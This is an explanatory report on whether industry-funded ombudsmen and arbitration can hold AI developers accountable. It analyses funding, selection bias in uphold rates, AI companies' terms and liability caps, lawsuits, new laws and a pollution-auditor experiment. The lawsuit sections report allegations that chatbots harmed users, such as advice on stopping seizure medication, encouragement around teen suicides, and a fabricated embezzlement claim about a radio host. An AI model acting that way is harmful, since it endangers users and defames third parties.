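# Can industry-funded redress bodies hold AI developers accountable to affected users?

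## What is an industry-funded redress body, and how can its fairness be judged?

An industry-funded redress body is an organisation that hears people's complaints against firms, can recommend or order a remedy, and is funded by the firms it judges. In many countries, banks, insurers, phone companies and energy suppliers must belong to one. Customers can usually complain for free and without a lawyer, which makes these bodies far easier to use than a court. However, they may favour the firms that fund them. Proposals for bodies to hear complaints about AI systems borrow from these designs and raise the same concern.

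Most industry-funded redress bodies descend from the ombudsman, an office Sweden created in 1809 to investigate citizens' complaints about government and report to parliament. Beqiraj, Garahan and Shuttleworth (2018), in *Ombudsman schemes and effective access to justice*, trace its spread around the world from the 1960s and then into private industry. They also warn that some schemes with "ombudsman" in their name lack independence or impartiality. According to Gill and Hirst's *Defining Consumer Ombudsmen* (2016), British firms adopted the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by choice. Unlike public ombudsmen, the private ones could make decisions that bound a firm, and could judge whether a firm's decision was right as well as whether it had followed proper procedure. They were also funded by the firms they investigated.

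### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a British bank charges a customer £400 in fees that she believes it never disclosed. She has to complain to the bank first. Once the bank sends its "final response", or misses the deadline for sending one, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to handle financial complaints.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our process* describes how staff handle a complaint against a bank. They check that the bank has had a chance to respond and that the complaint falls within their remit, then ask for documents. If either side misses the deadline, staff may proceed with what they have. Early in the investigation, the bank may make a new offer within 14 days. If the two sides don't settle, a case handler considers the law, regulations and good practice, and tells them what the bank should do, if anything. Most complaints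 end at this stage. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which the bank must carry out if the customer accepts it in time. A customer who rejects the decision can still sue.

Few complaints reach an outside redress body. In Australia, people made 748,501 complaints to their telecoms providers in 2025–26, and 6.9% of them, about 52,000, went on to the industry's ombudsman, according to Telecompaper's *Telco complaints fall 10.8% but TIO referrals remain elevated*. An outside body sees only the complaints that remain after the firm's own complaints process.

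With arbitration, by contrast, the customer agrees in the small print, before any dispute exists, that either side can force a later dispute out of court and in front of a private arbitrator, whose ruling is final for both. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau surveyed 1,007 credit card holders for its *Arbitration Study* (2015) and found that those with an arbitration clause generally did not know whether they could sue, or wrongly thought they could.

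### Who pays, who joins and who decides

Six designs recur. The entries below give the usual arrangement, and individual schemes depart from it.

| Type | Who pays | Which firms must join | Who picks the decision-maker | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory sector ombudsman (UK Financial Ombudsman Service) | All firms in the sector | Every firm the law covers | The body, under a board that public authorities appoint | The firm, if the complainant accepts |
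| Compulsory-membership scheme (Australian and New Zealand finance) | Member firms | Every licensed firm, sometimes with a choice of scheme | The scheme's board | Usually the firm, if the complainant accepts |
| Contractual arbitration | Mostly the firm, partly the consumer | None; the contract commits the customer | The parties, or the arbitration company the contract names | Both sides |
| Manufacturer-sponsored programme (US car warranties) | The manufacturer | None; makers opt in | The organisation the maker hires | Varies; often the maker only |
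| Certified market of competing bodies (EU online platforms) | Mostly the platform, case by case | Platforms above a size threshold must take part | The user picks the body; the body picks the reviewer | No |
| Single-company board (Meta's Oversight Board) | One company | Only that company | The company at first, later the board and its trustees | By the company's own promise, on single cases |

The second row covers private companies that the law requires firms to join, such as the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. It describes itself as a non-government ombudsman (AFCA, 2026), but its decisions can bind financial firms.

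People already disagree about whether firms or users should be able to choose between redress bodies. None of the ten experts Gill and Hirst interviewed supported competition between schemes, and one argued that firms would choose whichever scheme served them best. This is a serious argument, but six of the ten were ombudsmen, who would probably not welcome competitors, and Ombudsman Services, an industry-funded scheme, had commissioned the research.

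These bodies get their money mainly from levies and case fees. Every member firm pays the levy, whether or not anyone complains about the firm, while a case fee is charged for each complaint that reaches the body. For 2026/27, the Financial Ombudsman Service set a compulsory levy of £86 million and a fee of £680 a case. It planned to resolve 266,500 cases, so if every case carried the full fee, case fees would bring in about £180 million, about twice as much as the levy.

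A levy costs a firm the same however it treats its customers, but a case fee gives it a reason to keep complaints away, either by treating people well or by paying them off. A bank that is sure it would win a £200 complaint still saves money by handing over the £200, because defending the complaint costs £680. When Australia's scheme, AFCA, redesigned its charges, it said in its funding consultation that five free complaints a year would ease the pressure on firms to settle early "for commercial reasons". Its *User charge* rules also tie the cost of a complaint to the stage at which it closes.

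Case fees also concentrate the cost among fewer firms. AFCA's *2023-24 Annual Review now available* reported 47,575 members, of whom 17% had a complaint against them that year. AFCA estimated that about 98% of members would pay less than A$400 a year in total, according to Money Management's *AFCA updates FY26 fee rise*. Much of the remaining cost must fall on a small group of repeat players, which have the most reason to care how the body decides.

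A fee can vary with the result without giving the ombudsman a financial stake in it. In Britain, when a professional representative brings a complaint and the customer wins, the firm pays £680 and the representative pays £80. When the firm wins, it pays £500 and the representative pays £260. The ombudsman receives £760 either way.

### Independence, impartiality and accountability

A redress body's independence depends on who appoints and can dismiss its decision-makers, who controls its budget, and whether a member firm can pressure the person deciding its case. Under the Australian Treasury's *Benchmarks for Industry-based Customer Dispute Resolution* (2015), decision-making and administration should be independent of the participating firms. Schemes usually place a board between the firms that fund them and the people who decide cases. FSCL's *Independent review* (2025) describes a New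 Zealand scheme funded by membership and case fees, whose directors are responsible for protecting the decision-maker's independence. When Canada's banks created an ombudsman in 1996, they put five bankers and six outsiders on its board, and only a unanimous vote of the outsiders could remove the ombudsman, according to an early-2000s article in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*.

That article goes on to argue that an ombudsman for a whole industry cannot be accused of bias because it is independent of the firm in the dispute. But an ombudsman can be independent of one bank and still be quite sympathetic to banks in general.

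A redress body is impartial if it would reach the same decision were the parties to swap their wealth, their names and their likelihood of appearing before it again. The *Best Practice Dispute Resolution Standards* from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) rightly list impartiality separately from independence, because an ombudsman with a secure post may have spent twenty years in banking and share a banker's sense of what is normal, while an arbitrator chosen under the firm's contract may decide every case on its merits. Impartiality does not require identical rules for both sides. Gill and Hirst cite a former ombudsman who called the system deliberately weighted towards consumers, since a decision binds the firm only if the consumer accepts it. That weighting helps consumers bring complaints and leaves them free to reject the decision, but it has no bearing on who should win.

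A firm is accountable if it has to answer the complaint, repair the harm and change the practice behind it. (The Treasury's benchmarks use "accountability" for the body's own duty to publish its decisions and report systemic problems.) An impartial body can still fail to hold firms accountable. The Canadian ombudsman could only make recommendations and had to name any bank that refused them. This arrangement held because no bank had refused by the time the *Policy Options* article appeared. Getting a firm to change a practice is harder than getting it to pay one customer, because an ombudsman's decision sets no precedent. Some schemes work around this limit. In 2023–24 Australia's scheme reported 97 systemic issues to regulators and obtained A$44.7 million for more than 159,000 people beyond those whose individual complaints it had resolved. Critics doubt that such efforts achieve much. Gill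 and Hirst quote one who called the ombudsman "a public pacifier", a cheap way to calm people while nothing fundamental changes.

### Why an uphold rate cannot show bias

The uphold rate is the share of decided complaints that end wholly or partly in the complainant's favour. It is not enough on its own to judge whether a body is fair, although most bodies publish it and it is the first figure people look at when judging fairness.

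Two redress bodies can be equally fair and still uphold very different shares of complaints. Suppose bodies A and B each receive 1,000 complaints, of which 400 are strong and 600 are weak, and both decide every case correctly. Firms never settle the complaints sent to A, so it upholds 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Firms pay 300 of the strong complaints sent to B in full before it decides them, so it upholds 100 of the remaining 700, or 14%. In both cases all 400 people with strong complaints get their money, but B looks biased toward the industry.

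Body C leans towards firms and wrongly rejects a quarter of the strong complaints. If nobody settles there, its uphold rate is 30%, double that of the perfectly fair body B.

In Australia, AFCA's *Annual Review* for 2023–24 shows that 4,281 complaints went to a formal determination, and the firm won 70% of them. Another 99,853 closed earlier, of which 72% ended by agreement or in the complainant's favour and only 2% in the firm's favour. About 70% of all complaints ended in an agreement or a win for the complainant, but determinations alone, which were about 4% of the total, would suggest that complainants usually lose. The overall figure is also imperfect, because "by agreement" covers a customer who accepted a tenth of what she was owed as well as one who got everything.

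In Canada in 2001, ombudsmen employed by the banks completed over 1,500 investigations and found for the customer in a majority. The outside ombudsman, who heard the appeals, completed nearly 200 and found for the customer in about a sixth. It is more likely that the banks had already conceded the good complaints than that their own staff were fairer to customers. The article also notes that the outside ombudsman's rate was falling and infers that the banks had improved their internal handling. That may be right, but the rate would also have fallen if the outside ombudsman had increasingly favoured the banks.

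Recording rules can widen the gap. When a British firm makes an early offer under the ombudsman's proactive settlement scheme and the customer accepts, the half-yearly data do not count the case as a change in the customer's favour. Arbitration records are even less complete. Of 1,060 consumer finance cases filed in 2010 and 2011, the CFPB could establish that arbitrators had decided just under a third and that the parties had settled about a quarter. The rest ended in unknown ways or lay dormant. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Arbitration Study* criticises the CFPB's work for lacking data on the terms of settlements, which the paper regards as the typical outcome.

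Legal scholars have worked on this problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes reaching trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, restate the model. Each side estimates the chance that the claimant will win. Call the claimant's estimate P<sub>p</sub> and the defendant's P<sub>d</sub>. If J is the sum at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling, the case goes to trial only when

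P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

A dispute reaches a decision only when the claimant is more optimistic than the defendant by a margin larger than the saving from a settlement, measured as a share of the sum in dispute. Gaps that large arise mainly in close cases, so clear cases tend to settle before a decision. In Klerman and Lee's example, the same small difference in how the two sides read the facts puts their estimates of the claimant's chances 34 percentage points apart when the case is on the legal borderline, but only about 2 points apart when it is far from it.

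For the £200 complaint with the £680 fee, the right-hand side of the formula is 3.4, ignoring the cost of settling. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so in the model that complaint always settles. Real firms sometimes refuse to settle anyway, perhaps because a reputation for paying attracts more claims.

In later models, one side can know more than the other. If the firm knows the facts and the customer does not, the firms most likely to lose accept settlement offers and the rest go to a decision. Claimants therefore win less often than they would if every case were decided. A complaint against a bank looks much more like this, because the bank holds the records.

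The selection of cases for trial rather than settlement does not always run the same way, which makes it harder to correct for. In American medical malpractice, claims that involved a real error went to trial less often than claims that did not (10% against 23%). In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time ignored private settlements and took jury verdicts anyway. Juries found the accused guilty in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of the contested ones, so there the weak cases had settled. Confidential records from New York injury lawyers showed almost no selection.

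Uphold rates still have some value. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's view that selection is so strong that win rates can reveal nothing about the law or the judges. They cite a study of employment discrimination suits in which win rates changed with the quality of the cases. Claimants won less often during recessions, when people with weaker cases had more reason to sue. If one body's uphold rate drops suddenly, with no change in who complains or how firms settle, that is a reason to look closer.

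### What better evidence looks like

The cleanest test of fairness is to assign complaints at random to different bodies or decision-makers. Strong and weak complaints are then spread evenly, so a lasting difference in results must come from whoever is deciding. Such tests are rare across bodies, because a contract, a statute or one of the parties normally determines which body hears a complaint. They are easier to run within a single body, but there they can only show that some decision-makers differ from others. If all the decision-makers are biased in the same way, the test will not detect it.

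Researchers can also compare similar cases across forums, matching them on the product, the type of claim, the amount in dispute and whether the complainant had a lawyer. In the CFPB's data, almost every consumer who sued in federal court had a lawyer, compared with roughly 60% in arbitration, so comparing results without matching would partly measure the effect of having a lawyer. Even careful matching can't account for factors missing from the records, such as how good the customer's evidence was.

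The third method is to review closed case files. The malpractice figures come from a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts read claim files and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Because the experts read both settled and litigated claims, the researchers could compare each claim's merit with its outcome, which is impossible with an uphold rate alone. The same could be done with an ombudsman's closed cases, if the reviewers were independent of the firms and did not know the outcomes. They would still depend on the paperwork, so they would miss any document that the bank never handed over.

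## What can a person harmed by an AI system do today?

AI developers have no sector ombudsman like those for banks. A person harmed by a chatbot can complain to the company that runs it, take the company to arbitration or court, or report it to a public authority. People with severe injuries and a lawyer have the best chance of obtaining a remedy. Someone who has lost a few hundred dollars will rarely find any of these routes worth pursuing.

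### What the companies' own terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, which now runs xAI's chatbot Grok) each let users appeal to the company if their account is suspended, but their consumer terms set up no appeal for someone who followed bad medical advice or whose AI agent bought the wrong thing. That person can write to customer support, and if support turns her down, her options depend largely on her contract with the company.

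Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user outside Europe first sends the company a notice through an online form. The two sides then have 60 days to settle. After that, either can start arbitration with National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private company that OpenAI chose. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer, hears the case, by video if possible. The user gives up the right to a jury and to a class action, in which many people sue together, but can still go to a small-claims court.

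Users can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, but few will have a dispute with a chatbot that soon. Many probably never notice the clause, given that few credit card holders in the CFPB's survey knew whether they could sue.

OpenAI's terms don't specify who pays the arbitrator, so that depends on the rules of its arbitration company, NAM. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, uses a different company, JAMS. Under JAMS's consumer standards, a consumer who brings a claim pays at most $250 and the business pays the rest. This keeps arbitration cheap for users, but it means the arbitrator's fee comes mostly from the company facing the claim.

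OpenAI has also limited the fees it faces when many people file similar claims. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees, so a thousand similar claims would cost 20 sets of fees instead of a thousand. Batching saves everyone time, but a thousand sets of fees would have given the company a strong reason to settle.

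Not every company requires arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and Google (2026) sends them to the courts of Santa Clara County. Neither company's terms rule out class actions. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to sue in one of two Texas counties and prohibit class actions. They provide for arbitration only if the choice of Texas courts is unenforceable. The arbitration would be confidential, and each side would pay its own costs unless the law required otherwise.

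For Character.AI's terms, the table below relies on Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review that quotes several clauses word for word. Its ratings deserve little weight, since it wrongly lists an arbitration clause for Anthropic. The last column shows the most each company would owe under its terms to a free user and to someone who has paid $20 a month for a year.

| Company | Where a dispute goes | Class actions | Cap on what the company owes | Free user / paying user |
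|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NAM arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | Barred | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 / $240 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco courts | Not barred | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | $100 / $120 |
| Google | Santa Clara County courts | Not barred | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $200 / $240 |
| SpaceXSI | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback | Barred | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is more | $100 / $240 |
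| Character.AI, according to Terms.Law | JAMS arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | Barred | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is more | $100 / $240 |

These caps hold only as far as the law allows. Google and SpaceXSI exempt gross negligence and wilful misconduct from their caps. In April 2025 California's supreme court held, in a dispute between two food companies, that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Europeans have more protection. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland does not limit the company's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. So a cap may well fail in a case about a death, but it is much more likely to hold against an ordinary user who complains that the product gave a careless answer.

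Deadlines can matter as much as caps. According to Terms.Law, Character.AI gives users one year to bring any claim. SpaceXSI allows one year for claims under federal law and two years and a day for those under state law.

### What has happened in court

Some families have sued despite these terms. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the chatbot was a defective product. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

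No jury heard the case. Terms.Law, citing CNN, reports that the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas reportedly settled as well. The terms were still private in July 2026. The settlements may have been good for the families, but no judge or jury has decided whether the chatbot was defective. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, so another family would have to argue the same points from the beginning.

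Character.AI pushed one Texas case towards arbitration. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a US Senate subcommittee that her teenage son had harmed himself after months of using the app. She testified that when she sued, the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She said the company made clear that she would face years of appeals unless she agreed to arbitrate. She then filed for arbitration to get the contract declared void, but the company refused to take part.

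This is one side's account. If it is accurate, the company used the clause to keep the case out of court without accepting the alternative the clause offered. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so A.F. had a reasonable argument, but for a time she had nowhere to make it.

A company can also use its terms of use as a defence in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to the terms he had clicked through, which required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited users from getting around its safety measures. It also relied on the clause limiting its liability, and argued that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines' lawyers blamed the product's design.

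New suits keep arriving. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI in one week of October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. That same week Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families in such cases, announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule their daughter followed to come off her anti-seizure medicine. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another mother's suit. These are allegations, and a company may have good answers to some of them.

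Most of these cases concern a death or a severe injury. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so they choose cases where the damages could be large. The lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to the harms that AI systems cause most often.

A privacy case suggests how much a class waiver can be worth to a company. According to FKKS's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable*, a law firm note, a plaintiff filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 5 May 2026, alleging that third parties collected what users typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff estimates that the class includes millions of people, and damages under California law are $5,000 per violation. One violation each for a million people would total $5 billion. If the court enforces the arbitration clause, each person would have to bring a separate $5,000 claim, and most would never do so.

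State attorneys general don't face this obstacle, since a state never accepted the terms. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not prevent a federal agency from suing the employer, and the same reasoning should apply to a state suing over harm to its residents. Besides the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, Kentucky has sued the company behind Character.AI and its founders (Kentucky Attorney General, *Complaint*). Public suits can force a company to change its product for everyone, which a private settlement seldom does. But the state chooses and controls the case, including when to settle, and an injured user gets money only if the state asks for it and wins.

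### What new laws add

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets people sue operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for social and emotional conversation. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break, and publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide. According to Terms.Law's summary, damages are at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

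Recovery of legal fees is probably the most useful part for people with smaller claims, because a lawyer can take on a $1,000 case if the losing company pays for the work. But the right covers only breaches of those specific duties, so a person who lost money because a general-purpose assistant misread a tax form could not use it. An arbitration clause can also apply, since American courts generally enforce such clauses for claims under statutes. New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

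In the European Union, the AI Act gives people two rights, but no right to compensation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but need not resolve the complainant's own case. Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

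An explanation may be a useful first step towards a claim. But the right to an explanation does not entitle the person harmed to a new decision, and it applies to the employer or the bank, not to the company that built the model.

The AI Liability Directive, a second EU law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to get compensation in cases where a claimant has to prove that a company was at fault. A claimant may be able to prove that a company was careless, but proving that its carelessness produced a particular output is much harder. Under the proposal, if a claimant showed that the company was careless and that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed the causal link, which the company could have tried to rebut. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw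 no agreement.

The new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must apply it to products released after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. A company cannot exclude or cap this liability in its terms, so the $100 limits would not apply.

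Two of its rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

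The directive does not cover a chatbot released before the deadline unless a later update substantially changes it. Otherwise the chatbot falls under the old rules, which date from 1985 and leave it unclear whether software is a product. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system would need to turn to data-protection or equality law.

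Australia's government committed in November 2024 to a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The version that emerged in November 2026 reportedly lets users sue. That would be a real change, because Australians' main outside route for complaints about online content has been a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. SpaceXSI's terms direct Australian users of Grok to the Commissioner if they want to complain outside the company. How much a right to sue would help people with modest losses depends on the cost of a case and on who pays if they lose.

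### Who has no practical route

Suppose an American who pays $20 a month for Grok lets it book a flight, and it books the wrong date, losing her $600. Under SpaceXSI's terms, she is responsible for what the AI does on her behalf. If she disputes that, she must sue in Texas under Texas law, and she cannot sue jointly with other customers. The terms also cap what she can recover, at $240 if she has subscribed for a year, so suing would not be worthwhile.

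She would not do much better elsewhere. With OpenAI she could use a small-claims court or arbitration by video, which may be easier for a customer in Ohio than going to court in San Francisco, but the cap would again be $240. Anthropic and Google do not bar class actions, but a class action needs many people with similar complaints, and her wrong booking may be an isolated case. A free ombudsman would suit a complaint of this size much better.

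People who never agreed to the terms are better off in theory, because they have not promised to arbitrate and a cap in someone else's contract generally does not limit what they can claim. The position of a dead user's relatives is less certain, because American courts disagree about whether a person's arbitration agreement binds relatives who sue over the death. The Texas supreme court held in 2009 that a dead worker's arbitration agreement covered his family's claim over his death, while a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected that view in a nursing-home case in 2013.

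People harmed by an AI system they did not use have a harder time. They must find out that an AI system was involved, then find a law under which the company owed them anything. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated a false summary describing the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler. Walters, who had no part in the conversation, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. He lost partly because the court reasoned that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and so would not have taken the summary as fact.

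Some outsiders can complain to a redress body if the harm came from a deployer in a sector that has one. A British customer whose bank rejects her loan application based on an AI model's output can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which judges the bank's conduct regardless of the software it used. A rejected job applicant has no equivalent ombudsman.

Users and outsiders both have trouble proving their claims. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone complains, so a claimant often can't reproduce what happened. She may have the transcript, but the company has the instructions it gave the model, the results of its safety tests and any internal warnings about her conversation. She may also lose the transcript. SpaceXSI's terms provide for the deletion of private chats, which can take up to 30 days,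 and Anthropic reserves the right to delete a user's conversations when it closes her account. A parent who learns of the harm months later may have no transcript to show a court.

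## How can paying or choosing the decision-maker bias a decision?

Most people who complain about a bank or a broker do so once or twice in their lives, while the firm may answer hundreds of complaints a year. In 1974 the American law professor Marc Galanter built a theory of litigation on that difference in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He called parties like the customer one-shotters and parties like the firm repeat players. A repeat player expects further cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run. A one-shotter's claim is either so large that losing it would be a disaster or so small that it isn't worth the cost of pursuing.

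Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player, a party that is often in similar disputes. Before any dispute, a firm in this position writes the contract, keeps records with the next complaint in mind, and lobbies over the rules. Once a dispute starts, it has specialists on hand and spreads their cost over many cases. Its reputation makes its threats believable. It can also take risks in a single case, because it can make up a loss over many others.

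A company can also choose which cases to fight. Galanter cites a study of American carmakers whose dealers sued them under a law meant to protect dealers. A maker could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a good ruling would help it in later cases. It could settle the suits where the facts favoured the dealer, so the courts mostly saw suits where they did not. This advantage is weaker before an ombudsman, whose decisions set no precedent, but an ombudsman who has rejected many complaints about a clause will probably reject the next one.

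Familiarity alone can also favour parties who use a court often. In one court that Galanter describes, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the most frequent creditors came each day. Over several months, the clerk and these creditors got to know each other well, and the clerk became readier to accept the creditor's version of events than the debtor's. The researcher who observed the court saw no other favouritism.

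Galanter distinguished repeat players from powerful people. A destitute alcoholic who is often in court is a repeat player with almost none of these advantages. But most repeat players in America were larger and richer than their opponents, and would have an advantage even before a judge whom neither side pays or picks. An industry-funded body can increase that advantage if the firm can influence the decision-maker's income or career.

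### The channels of influence

Galanter thought the same pattern appeared in regulation. He cited a study of parking rules near a pier, which came to suit the shipping company and the dockworkers, who were always there, rather than one-time visitors. This drift of an overseer towards the interests of those it oversees is usually called capture.

Most obviously, a firm that pays the decision-maker directly can pay more for a decision it likes. Even when the fee is fixed, a firm that helps to choose the arbitrator can look for one whose past decisions suit it, as can a carmaker that chooses the organisation to hear its customers' warranty claims. A decision-maker who hopes for more work also has a reason to please whoever hands it out, even if nobody makes an offer or a threat.

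The influence of a decision-maker's training, such as an ombudsman's earlier career in banking, is harder to see. Information also matters, because the firm holds the file on the dispute and often knows far more than the customer about the person deciding it.

A member's threat to leave puts pressure on the whole organisation, because a body that loses a large member loses income. This happened to Canada's banking ombudsman when some banks moved to a competitor. Managers may then worry about the next departure, even if the staff who decide cases never think about it.

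Payment, selection, renewal and the threat to leave all depend on the firm having something to give or withhold. Defenders of industry funding can reasonably argue that a compulsory charge unrelated to outcomes leaves the firm very little to bargain with. Suppose the law requires every bank to belong to one ombudsman scheme, and a public authority sets each bank's levy according to its size. A bank pays the same whether it wins or loses its cases. It can't withhold the money, ask for a friendlier ombudsman or take its complaints elsewhere, and the ombudsman, who earns a salary, gains nothing by pleasing it. Companies' taxes help to pay judges in much the same way, and hardly anyone thinks those taxes buy a company favourable rulings.

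The reply does not cover training or information. Banks can also lobby together over the size of the levy, even if no single bank can change its own bill. How far sector levies work this way in practice is a separate question, but if the argument is right, cutting the tie between a firm and the person who judges it should change the judgements.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested for a version of this bias in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

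Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw an auditor's licence for a false report. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

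Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, their report for one of the funders, that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. So the market seems to have driven out honest auditors as well as tempting others to misreport.

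The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. In 240 of them, chosen at random, nothing changed. In the other 233 the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
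- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the unchanged plants, without warning the auditors. For particulates (dust and soot from the boiler), auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Some plants were much cleaner than their reports, presumably because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely reported compliance.

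The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the reformed plants in the band just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

Most of the change seems to have come from the incentives rather than from better auditors volunteering for the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. The comparison with the engineers' readings points the same way for these firms but is less precise.

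Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the unchanged group account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

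In a parallel experiment, the researchers increased government inspections from about two to four a year. Early results showed more citations but no clear fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inspections were still several steps away from any threat of punishment. An honest finding changes a firm's behaviour only if it has consequences, whether it comes from an auditor or a redress body.

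The reform made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when the fee is flat. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and skip the work, or accept a bribe. Most ombudsmen already have pooled funding and assigned cases, but few have outsiders redo a fifth of their decisions.

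Unlike a levy, the pool cost the plants nothing, because the researchers raised the money for it. An auditor on a flat fee probably doesn't care where the money comes from, but an industry paying into the pool might care a good deal about how strict the auditors were.

Auditing also differs from adjudication. An emission has a true value, which a second team can measure ten days later. Whether a broker's advice was unsuitable, and how much it cost the customer, is partly a matter of judgement, so a second reviewer who disagrees with the first may be wrong. Nobody at the factories argued on behalf of the people downstream, whereas a complainant can object to a bad argument. The auditors were also inventing numbers, which few people could do unknowingly, while an arbitrator can favour firms and sincerely believe that she is being fair. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how biased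 a redress body would be, but it does show that qualified, licensed professionals can report quite differently once the firm no longer picks and pays them.

### Arbitrators whom the parties choose

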